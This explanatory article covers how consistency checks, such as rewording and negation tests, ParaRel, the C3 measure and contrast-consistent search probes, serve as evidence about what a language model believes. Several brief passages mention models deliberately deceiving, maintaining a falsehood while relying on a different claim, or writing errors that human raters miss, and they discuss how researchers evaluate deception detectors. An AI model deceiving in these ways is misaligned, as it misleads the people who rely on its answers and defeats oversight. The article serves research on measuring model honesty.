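# Consistency checks as evidence about what a language model believes, and their limits

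## What is a consistency check, and what could it show about a model's beliefs?

A consistency check tests whether a language model's answers, or its internal states, agree across prompts where they should. For example, a researcher may ask a model the same question in ten wordings, or ask it about a statement and then about the opposite statement. Some researchers take agreement as a sign that the model believes its answer, or that it knows something about itself. Researchers can run these checks without knowing the correct answers, which makes the method attractive for questions nobody can settle yet, such as forecasts, and for judging whether a model is honest.

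A consistency check directly measures whether a model's answers are stable. But a model can repeat an answer that it does not believe, and it can believe something false. How strongly consistent answers support a conclusion about belief or truth therefore depends on what else could have made them agree.

### Language models, activations and probes

A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text a person feeds in is the prompt. After the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. To write a whole answer, a chatbot's software picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

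A language model does a long calculation to get from the prompt to a prediction. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, where the numbers for later tokens take in information from earlier ones. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Anyone with full access to the model can read and even change them, but only experiments can establish what a given pattern of activations represents. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the activations alone. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs thousands of true and false statements through the model, records the activations at the end of each statement, and adjusts the probe until its outputs match the statements' true or false labels.

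A model's answers can differ from what it has learned, which limits the simpler method of asking it what it believes. In the first phase of training, developers adjust the model to better predict the next token of existing text, which includes fiction, jokes and common mistakes. Later they adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. Both phases reward text that suits the context, which may not match what the model has learned. A model may have learned the correct answer to a medical question and still write the popular misconception, because the prompt reads like a forum post in which the misconception would come next. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, add that a model probably does not look up an internal record when someone asks about its beliefs. It only has to give a reply that fits its training. A better prompt does not solve this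 problem, since anything included in the prompt or left out of it can affect the reply.

### The kinds of check

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Five kinds of check are most relevant to what a model believes.

| Check | What ought to hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The same question gets the same answer | "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Australia's capital Canberra?" both get "yes" |
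| Negation | A statement and its denial get opposite verdicts | A model that rejects "Penguins can fly" accepts "Penguins cannot fly" |
| Repeated sampling | The same prompt, run again, gets the same answer | Twenty runs of "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" give one year |
| Logical relations | Answers to different questions fit together | A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup gives it at least 50% to survive the group stage |
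| Self-prediction | The model's forecast of its own answer comes true | A model forecasts that its reply to a prompt will be "yes", and in a separate run it replies "yes" |

The World Cup example comes from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which also gives the general form of such tests. If some inputs satisfy a relation P, then the true answers must satisfy a relation Q. The researcher looks for inputs that satisfy P but for which the model's answers violate Q. In the simplest case, rewording, P is "these questions mean the same" and Q is "these answers are the same". Passing this test is called paraphrase invariance.

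In repeated sampling, the prompt stays the same and the answers differ only by chance, because chatbots usually pick each token partly at random. Novikova and colleagues warn that setting this randomness high can make a model look less consistent than it is, since it makes the model produce words it normally wouldn't.

Researchers can run some of these checks on a model's activations as well as on its answers. They usually use contrast pairs, in which the same question is completed once with "Yes" and once with "No". Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe, without labels, to confidently classify one half of each pair as true and the other as false.

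### Four standards for a belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. At any moment, people are thinking about only a few of their beliefs. For a language model, a workable counterpart is an internal state through which the model treats a claim as true, and which it relies on to answer, reason and act. Such a belief may be false, whereas knowledge is a true belief or, more loosely, correct information stored in the model.

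A system can store or represent something without believing it, just as a person can picture a fire in the kitchen without believing there is one. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats this as the central difficulty: even if a model's internal states represent the world, it may be that none of them are beliefs, because belief has a special standard, truth, and a false belief is defective.

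The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that a pattern in a model's activations, together with a method for reading it, would need to meet to count as a belief. The requirements are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer, because if beliefs help to explain a model's success, many of them should be true. High accuracy can mislead, however. Researchers can only label settled questions, and on those questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. For example, in their earlier paper Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a set of truth probes, first designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, on Meta's LLaMA 30b. The probes classified 81 to 83% of a set of scientific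 facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, which is worse than chance. Even after training on other negated sentences, new probes reached only 53 to 60%. The probes had probably learned some feature that accompanied truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

Coherence is the standard closest to a consistency check. The readings should obey logic or the rules of probability, at least roughly. Sentences that express the same state of affairs, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same reading. A method that gives readings for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also give one for the two joined by "and". Checking for coherence doesn't require knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has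 an even number of stars, but coherent probabilities for "even" and "odd" must add up to 1.

The same freedom from answer keys explains why Herrmann and Levinstein hold that coherence alone is not enough. Many things besides belief are coherent. Let x be any statement and C the claim that people commonly believe x. For every probability function,

Pr(x and C) + Pr(not-x or not-C) = 1.

A probe could score the statement by the first term and its negation by the second. The two scores would always sum to 1, so the probe would pass a negation check even though it was tracking "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". The identity holds for any property in place of C. Checking further rules of probability would rule out some of the properties the probe might be tracking but leave a great many, because the facts of an imagined world, or the opinions of a careful person who is wrong, can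 be as coherent as the truth.

Uniformity requires one method of reading to work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers or plants. Without it, a researcher could not train a probe on questions with known answers and then rely on it for questions without them. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement and acknowledge some evidence against it. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that affirmative and negated statements about cities had different directions in the activations separating true from false. A model might still track truth in different ways for different kinds of statements, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

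The last standard is use, which requires that the model rely on the state. If a researcher shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side, and the model then recommends a newspaper over an umbrella for a walk in the rain, the state was functioning as a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of someone who forecasts the market well by reversing the stock tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts draw entirely on the uncle's advice, but he does not believe them, because he buys shares on his own tips. A probe can likewise be accurate by extracting information that the model itself does not use. Tests of use are hard to design because nobody has a full account of how a model turns its information into text, and because an honest speaker and a deceiver both benefit from true beliefs but will say different things.

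Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs should also stay stable as new information comes in. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this by supposing, one at a time, each other claim that the model does not disbelieve. A belief's stability is the share of those claims under which its probability stays above the threshold for belief. Across 12 models, median stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, compared with 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs and 0.74 for the meanings of words. Among beliefs that started with matching probabilities, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. So one of two equally confident answers may be much easier to change than the other, and a check that only changes the wording would not detect the difference.

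### Belief without representations, and doubts about belief

All this assumes that a belief is something inside the model, but Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that on many accounts it is not. Dispositionalists identify belief with a tendency to act. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, a person believes a claim when they are inclined to act in ways that would get them what they want if the claim and their other beliefs were true. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief when attributing it, as part of a broadly rational pattern, predicts the system's behaviour well. Representationalists also require a stored content that matches the belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers these theories from least to most demanding and concludes that almost all of them allow beliefs in language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act.

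Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player hides a secret role, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each case came with 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, for instance whether to accept a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then tried to summarise the model's view of each case in a single number z between 0 and 1, which they inferred from some of the answers and used to predict the rest. With enough freedom one number could encode any behaviour at all, so they tied z to each yes-or-no decision j by a simple rule,

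log-odds of acting = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z, with βⱼ above 0,

under which a higher z can only make the action more likely.

For the most capable models, the rule ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It also worked on types of decision and subjects that were not used to fit it. In the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were noisier, and many needed better odds to accept the same choice when it was presented as a bet. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

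For an interpretationist, this is close to direct evidence of belief, and it is stronger than agreement among rewordings because the answers include decisions. But as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept every result and deny that it concerns belief. It is also unclear whose belief the number would describe. When they let two models reason about a case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which passage of reasoning preceded them. The belief may therefore belong more to a model in the middle of a particular conversation than to the model as such, and a character the model was playing could produce an equally tidy number.

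Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), Google DeepMind researchers who also favour the behavioural view, describe further problems with applying it. They note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that an observer can infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because the observer has a fair idea of what the animal wants. Nobody has a comparable idea of what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A model's apparent beliefs also shift easily with context. And a model that only converses takes no actions that an observer could compare with its words, so when it contradicts itself, the observer can't tell which statement is its real belief.

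Other writers doubt that the word "belief" applies to language models at all. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. It stores knowledge as an encyclopedia does, and people don't mean it literally when they say Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, clarified that this was a point about how to use words properly, not a claim that such systems can never have beliefs. On this view, "belief" ordinarily applies to creatures that can check the facts, such as whether a pot is full, and change what they do and say accordingly. The word fits a system better as it gains cameras, tools and ways to act. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing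 that models lack even implicit beliefs about what words mean, because they process statistical relations among tokens, whereas a human speaker would think about the places or people the words name.

The usual reply is that a system's task does not settle how the system performs it. An investor may care only about profit but still need beliefs about companies to make one. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking what is true may similarly be a good way to predict the next word, and that whether a given model does so is largely an empirical question. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues add that "it is only multiplying matrices" need not conflict with explaining what a model does by its beliefs, just as a description of a person's neurons does not conflict with explaining what the person does by theirs. They defend a modest position that permits talk of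 beliefs and desires, which require little on some theories, but urges more caution about consciousness. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, takes an intermediate position and speaks of "quasi-beliefs".

The reply seems right, but it only removes an argument that models cannot have beliefs. Showing that particular models do have them still requires evidence. Both camps can test whether a model meets the definition of belief that requires it to rely on the state, since this reliance should appear in behaviour and respond to changes in the activations.

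### What contradiction proves and agreement does not

A consistency check can show that a model has made an error, but not that its answers are correct. Two contradictory answers cannot both be true, so a researcher who finds such a pair has found an error, even without an answer key or knowing which answer is wrong. Fluri and colleagues used this to catch mistakes by Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level. Mirroring or rotating certain positions, which cannot alter who is winning, changed the program's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. Such failures were rare, but a novice could recognise them. Passing any number of checks does not rule out failing the next one, and even perfectly consistent answers could all be wrong.

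Contradiction proves less about belief. People contradict themselves too. Many will answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues use this case to warn against inferring from an isolated failure that a capacity is missing. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may be failing at something like perception, since it receives the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. In other cases, the model's belief may have changed between prompts because the second prompt contained a hint that the first did not. Widespread contradiction is still evidence against a settled belief, and that evidence grows stronger as researchers rule out these other explanations.

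Bayes' rule makes the weight of agreement precise. For any two explanations,

odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of agreement if the model has the belief ÷ probability of agreement under the rival explanation).

Suppose a researcher asks a yes/no question in ten wordings and gets the same answer each time. If the model were guessing, each of the last nine answers would match the first with probability ½, so all ten would agree with probability (½)⁹, or 1/512. Suppose also that a model with a real belief would give the same answer all ten times with probability 0.9, allowing for an occasional slip. Full agreement would then be 0.9 × 512, or about 460, times as likely if the model had a real belief as if it were guessing.

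Another rival explanation is that the model has no view on the question and responds to a cue present in every wording, perhaps a phrase that usually came before "yes" in the training text. If this gives full agreement with probability 0.85, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. A researcher who began with even odds between belief and cue should end at only about 51% for belief after ten matching answers.

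If each of the three explanations starts with a probability of one third, agreement between the answers raises the probability of belief to about 51% and of the cue to just under 49%, while guessing falls to about 0.1%. The cue gains nearly as much as belief because agreement is evidence only against explanations that predict disagreement.

More wordings of the same sort would barely help. If a second batch of ten also matched, and each explanation gave that result with the same probability as before, belief would stand at about 53% against the cue. A better test removes the cue. If the model would then have to guess, while a believer would go on answering as before, the next ten matching answers would favour belief by the full 460 to 1. The variety of the prompts matters more than their number, and the variety has to cover the rival that the researcher has in mind. At least five rivals deserve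 attention:

- A salient feature, meaning a property of the text that accounts for much of the variation in the activations, can drive every answer or every probe reading in the same direction.
- The model may be simulating a character, so that the steady opinion is the character's.
- The model may have learned a mistake and repeat it in every sample and wording, which makes it a self-consistent error.
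- Developers may have trained the model to give matching answers, which raises agreement whether or not a belief lies behind it.
- The model may be maintaining a falsehood, giving the same untrue answer each time while it relies on a different claim elsewhere.

Researchers have tried training models to give consistent answers, although Novikova and colleagues found few methods that achieve this. Their examples include fine-tuning on groups of equivalent questions with matching answers and training a model to imitate a more consistent one. After such training, a model's answers are more likely to agree even without an underlying belief, so passing a check is weaker evidence of belief. The simulated character is harder to deal with, because the same prompt can invite the model to play a part or change what it takes to be true. Smith and colleagues found it difficult to distinguish these two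 effects from each other or from deliberate deception.

A self-consistent error differs from the other four because the answer is false but the model may still believe it. Suppose a model places a town in the wrong country in all ten wordings of a question, books a train across the wrong border when asked to plan a visit, and works out the wrong currency for the trip. By the standard of use, the model believes the town is there, and it is mistaken. Another model might correctly answer "yes" ten times because of a cue in the question, and it may have no belief on the matter. Checking whether a claim is true therefore requires evidence from the world, such as a map, a measurement or the outcome of a forecast, while checking whether a model believes it requires evidence of what the model does with the claim. A traveller would prefer the second model's answers, but a researcher trying to catch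 lies would find none in the first model's answers about the town, because they match what it believes.

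## What does it show when a model answers rewordings of a question alike?

Asking a model the same question in several wordings is one of the most widely used consistency checks. Mismatched answers can be as hard to interpret as matching ones, because a rewording may change the question's meaning or a scoring program may misread an answer.

### Scoring the answers

The usual score for paraphrase invariance is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. Five wordings form 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to four of them and "Lyon" to one. The four "Paris" answers form 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 matching pairs, and "Lyon" matches nothing, so the score is 6 out of 10, or 60%. In general, if there are n wordings and answer a comes up cₐ times,

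score = sum over all answers of cₐ(cₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1).

The share of answer pairs that match depends partly on the number of wordings and the number of plausible answers. One odd answer among five lowers the score to 60%, but one among 20 lowers it only to 90%. A model that picks at random between "yes" and "no" will match itself on about half of all pairs, so 60% would be unimpressive on a yes/no question. The score also doesn't measure whether the answers are true. Four answers of "Lyon" and one of "Paris" would give the same 60% as four of "Paris" and one of "Lyon".

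Some researchers therefore also count the questions that a model gets right in every wording. For longer answers, they must decide what counts as a match. According to Novikova and colleagues, early studies compared the words of two answers, while later ones compare their meanings.

### ParaRel

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduces ParaRel, a test built from 328 sentence patterns that express 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which company makes a product. For example, "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ..." should both end with the same television network. When graduate students checked a sample of the patterns, they agreed that 95.5% were paraphrases. The consistency scores cover the 31 relations that allow only one correct answer.

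The team tested seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, early language models that learned to fill in missing words. They made the task easier by limiting each model to answers that fit the relation, such as network names. Even so, the models gave the same answer on only 49.8 to 61.1% of pairs. The table compares three of them with a simple rule that always gives the most common answer for a relation.

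| | Right on the standard wording | Pairs of wordings that agree | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8% | 49.8% | 16.7% |

The rule gives the same network for every series, so it is perfectly consistent without containing any information about *Homeland*. It also got every wording right more often than three of the seven models did. The models could be consistently wrong too. Elazar and colleagues show three wordings for which BERT-large named Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger, although the product's name contains the correct answer, Yahoo.

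BERT-large was still more consistent when it answered at least one wording of a question correctly. Its answers then matched on 65.2% of pairs, compared with 48.1% when it got every wording wrong. On capital cities, its answers matched on 92% of pairs, but its activations at the missing word clustered mostly by the wording of the sentence, not by the country it was about. A model can therefore give matching answers without having closely matching activations.

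### Model size and retrieval

Larger models do somewhat better on this test. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, cleaned up ParaRel, which had, for instance, listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of one games console. On the cleaned-up version, Meta's LLaMA answered 67% of pairs alike with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 71% with 65 billion. The share of facts it got right in every wording rose from 36% to 43%.

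Searching Wikipedia before answering helped more. Atlas, which does this and has only 330 million parameters, gave the same answer to both wordings in 74% of pairs. With the search turned off, that fell to 60%, though part of the drop may be because nobody had adapted Atlas to work without it. Search is a real improvement for someone who wants reliable answers, but the higher agreement is weaker evidence about what the model itself has learned, because two wordings that bring up the same Wikipedia passage will tend to get the same answer.

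### How stable newer models are

Newer models are more stable, but average accuracy can make them look more stable than they are. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They used a language model to write paraphrases and discarded any that were nearly identical to the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. They also turned off random sampling so that it could not cause differences between a model's answers.

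On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3% of the original wordings. Scoring each question by the model's most frequent result across all wordings gave 38.4%. Yet for 29.7% of the questions, the result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed with the wording. The two scores were close because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The highest share of questions with conflicting results, for any model on any question set, was nearly 48%, in the smallest model. Results changed less in larger models and in models that reasoned at length before answering, but they still changed.

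A model that is almost always right can seldom switch between right and wrong answers when the prompt changes. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave GPT-5 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three sets of instructions, one of which asked for only a letter. Accuracy stayed between 98.6 and 98.8%, so fewer than 3% of the questions can have switched between right and wrong between any two sets. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports similar stability on open-ended questions. Both models largely kept the central meaning of their answers across five rewordings of each of 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu.

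Rewordings that require some logic are harder. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four variants of each. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3%. Surface rewordings, such as a change to the passive voice, caused almost no trouble. Double negation and the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", caused much more.

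These failures are weak evidence about belief. One of the questions is whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. A model that gets this wrong has probably lost track of the negations, as a person might, and may still firmly believe that cats are mammals. More reasoning did not always help. With its reasoning setting on high, GPT-5.4 improved from 50 to 94% on questions with nested negation, but fell from 92 to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", because it kept answering that the answer could not be determined.

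### Adding a sentence instead of rewording

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested stability by adding a sentence on the same topic, but irrelevant to the answer, before the question. For instance, they preceded a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 with the remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They didn't reword the question itself, partly because a language model that writes paraphrases may change the meaning.

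The team ran 16 models on six sets of tasks. They collected 30 answers to each question in its original form and 30 with added sentences, and then compared how often each answer came up in the two groups. Their measure is cross-contextual consistency, or C3:

C3 = 1 − distance between the two distributions of answers,

where the distance runs from 0 to 1. If a model answers "Paris" 27 times out of 30 with and without the added sentences, and its other answers match too, the distance is 0 and C3 is 1.

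Wu and colleagues then measured how well C3 separated correct answers from wrong ones. The figures below are the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, averaged over the models. A score unrelated to correctness would get 0.5.

| Task | C3 | Agreement across repeated samples | Agreement across rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
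| Long factual texts | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

Stability predicted correct answers well in arithmetic but poorly in statistics, partly because the statistics answers included a cluster of self-consistent errors, wrong answers that the models kept giving whatever sentence was added. On the two factual tasks, the rank correlation between C3 and correctness was 0.62 and 0.64, where 1 would mean that both ranked the answers in the same order.

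The added sentences seem to have been neutral, since they did not systematically raise or lower accuracy when 26 models were tested on the statistics questions. The inference from stability to belief is less well supported. Wu and colleagues introduce C3 as a way to tell stable internal beliefs from superficial pattern matching, but they compared it with correct answers, not with any independent sign of belief. A model that guessed evenly between two answers, both with and without the added sentence, would also have a C3 close to 1, even though only about half of its answers would match.

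### Changed answers without a missing belief

A model may change its answer because the rewording has changed the question's meaning. "How many people live in Paris?" has one answer for the city and a much larger one for the metropolitan area, and a small change in wording can suggest either. One useful test, from the instructions for human checkers in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), is whether any possible evidence could support one version of a claim but not the other. "She runs the company" and "she owns the company" differ by this test, because a record showing that she sold her shares but stayed on as chief executive would support only the first.

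Scoring can also count compatible answers as inconsistent. Hagström and colleagues point out that ParaRel treats "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as different answers to where someone was born, although both can be true. They also found that models were less consistent when a pattern produced awkward English, such as "died at Edinburgh".

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring explains much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90% across 12 prompt templates when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a second language model judged the meaning of the answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. But when human raters read a sample of answers from six benchmarks, they found the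 same result under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions. At least one template changed the result for the other 27%. Bad scoring does exaggerate instability, but steady averages also conceal some of it, as Faghih and colleagues argue.

In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options can change a model's response. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that reordering the options made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions, although its overall abstention rate changed by only 0.21 percentage points. Earlier work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed the effect of order to a model's uncertainty between its top choices. A model whose answer depends on the order may therefore have only a weak belief, or none.

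A model may also have learned a fact that only some wordings bring out. Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign of this hidden knowledge, which in some cases added about 30% of the questions to a model's total. The inference is reasonable when the answer is an obscure name that nobody would guess. It is weaker when there are few plausible answers, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess right. A model with an independent 10% chance of guessing right on each wording would be right at least once in ten wordings about 65% of the time.

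### Stable answers without the expected belief

Some cues stay in the prompt however the question is reworded. A model can correctly name Nokia as the maker of the Nokia N9 by copying a word from the question, and paraphrases that keep the product's name won't reveal the copying.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) found a similar problem in 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov hid the questions and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, in eight random orders. The model picked the official answer all eight times for 1,419 questions, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku could often answer this way. GPT-5.6 still chose correctly on 51.5% of the rest without seeing the question, compared with 25% expected by chance.

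If a model can find the answer in the options alone, rewording the question may have no effect on it, though the model may still have relevant beliefs. In one case, the options for what a child under 14 may legally do included "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions", and only the first is legal language. A model that chooses it may recognise real law without knowing which law applies to children. A model that succeeds with the question hidden may still use the question when it can see it. But its correct and stable answers could also come from the options alone, and the researcher has to rule that out.

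A model's answers can also be stable because it calculates them. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They used 68 variants of the prompt to estimate the sure payment that each model valued the same as the gamble. After setting aside the most variable fifth of the results, they found that the estimate did not vary for GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6. It varied by at most 0.004 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by about 0.9 tokens for Claude Opus 5.

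The three stable models may answer consistently without having a settled attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that they simply work out the average payoff, 10 tokens, and compare it with the sure payment, which gives the same result in any wording. This fits the finding that older OpenAI models came closer to the average payoff when the format made the calculation easier, for example by letting them reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's attitude to risk also changed with the stakes. It was neutral about risk in a gamble worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average payoff to avoid the risk.

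Factual answers can be stable for the same reason. A model that works out 17 × 24 each time it is asked will give 408 for every wording without having stored the answer. It may believe the result once it has worked it out, but the matching answers are evidence of a reliable method, not of a belief it already held.

### What makes a set of rewordings informative

Good rewordings keep the meaning fixed and change as much else as possible, including the vocabulary, sentence structure, order of the options and form of the answer. People should check a sample of the rewordings for changes of meaning. Scorers should judge what each answer means and report the results question by question. Running each wording several times helps separate the effect of the wording from chance.

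The set should also include questions that look similar but have a different right answer. The rule that always gives the most common answer gets a perfect score on rewordings about *Homeland*, but it fails on questions about a series on another network. Gu and Chen included a negated version of every question, such as "Is the ground not wet?" alongside "Is the ground wet?" Their models got both versions right for 92 to 99% of the questions, which a model that always answered "yes" could not do. In a multiple-choice test, a researcher could keep the four options and change the question so that a different one is correct.

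One such question can provide stronger evidence than many paraphrases. In the earlier example of a cue that almost always leads to "yes", ten matching answers favoured belief over the cue by only 1.06 to 1. Suppose the researcher adds a question that contains the same cue but whose right answer is "no". If a model with a real belief would say "no" 95% of the time and a model that follows the cue would say it 5% of the time, a single "no" favours belief by 19 to 1.

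## How does contrast-consistent search look for beliefs without labelled answers?

Checks that use rewordings depend on what a model writes, which may differ from what it has learned. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) instead looks for consistency in the model's activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to answer yes/no questions from activations alone, without learning from labelled answers. They wanted a method for questions that people can't mark reliably, where a model trained to please human raters may write errors that the raters miss.

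Burns and colleagues say they are looking for the "beliefs" or "knowledge" inside a model, in quotation marks, but they measure success by the share of questions their method answers correctly. A high score therefore shows that the model's activations contain correct information, but not that the model uses it.

The method relies on a property of truth, which is that the answer to a clear-cut question cannot be both "yes" and "no". Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model's activations to have this property, so they thought a search for it would tend to find truth.

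### Building the pairs

The researcher starts by turning a list of questions into contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One half of each pair is true and the other false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. Other opposite answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a question about the sentiment of the film review "I loved this movie".

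The researcher then runs each half through the model separately and records the activations at the last token, usually in the final layer. This produces two long lists of numbers per question. The method never changes the model.

The two lists differ both because one text is true and the other false, and because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The endings could ruin the search, because a probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would never contradict itself, but would answer "yes" to every question. To remove the effect of the endings, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text. They do the same for the "No" texts.

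Suppose, for simplicity, that each text has only one activation. Ending in "Yes" adds 5 to it and ending in "No" subtracts 5, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1.

| Question | "Yes" text | After subtracting 5 | "No" text | After subtracting −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 6 | 1 | −6 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 4 | −1 | −4 | 1 |

After the subtraction, true texts have 1 and false texts have −1, whatever their endings. This works because the right answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. If the right answer were "yes" to both, both "Yes" texts would start at 6, their average would be 6, and the subtraction would leave 0, erasing the difference between true and false along with the difference between the endings.

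Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the two answers in each dataset, which requires labels. For example, if a bank wanted to know which of a thousand transfers were fraudulent, the right answer might be "no" for nearly all of them. The bank could not balance the list without already knowing many of the answers.

### The probe and its loss

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It then turns this total, z, into a reading between 0 and 1 with a formula called a sigmoid:

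p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A total of 0 gives a reading of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Let p₊ be the reading for the "Yes" half of a pair and p₋ the reading for the "No" half.

Instead of matching the readings to labels, CCS adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far the readings are from the pattern that truth should produce:

loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²,

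averaged over all the pairs. The first part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two readings add up to 1. The second is the confidence term, which is zero when the lower reading is 0.

After training, p₊ and 1 − p₋ are two estimates of the same thing, the probability that the answer is "yes". They may differ slightly, so CCS averages them:

reading for "yes" = ½ × (p₊ + (1 − p₋)).

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Reading for "yes" |
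|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table shows why the loss needs both terms. A probe trained with only the consistency term could reach a loss of 0 by giving 0.5 to every text. A probe trained with only the confidence term could do so by giving 0 to every text, which amounts to calling both "yes" and "no" false. With both terms, the loss is 0 only when one text in each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0.

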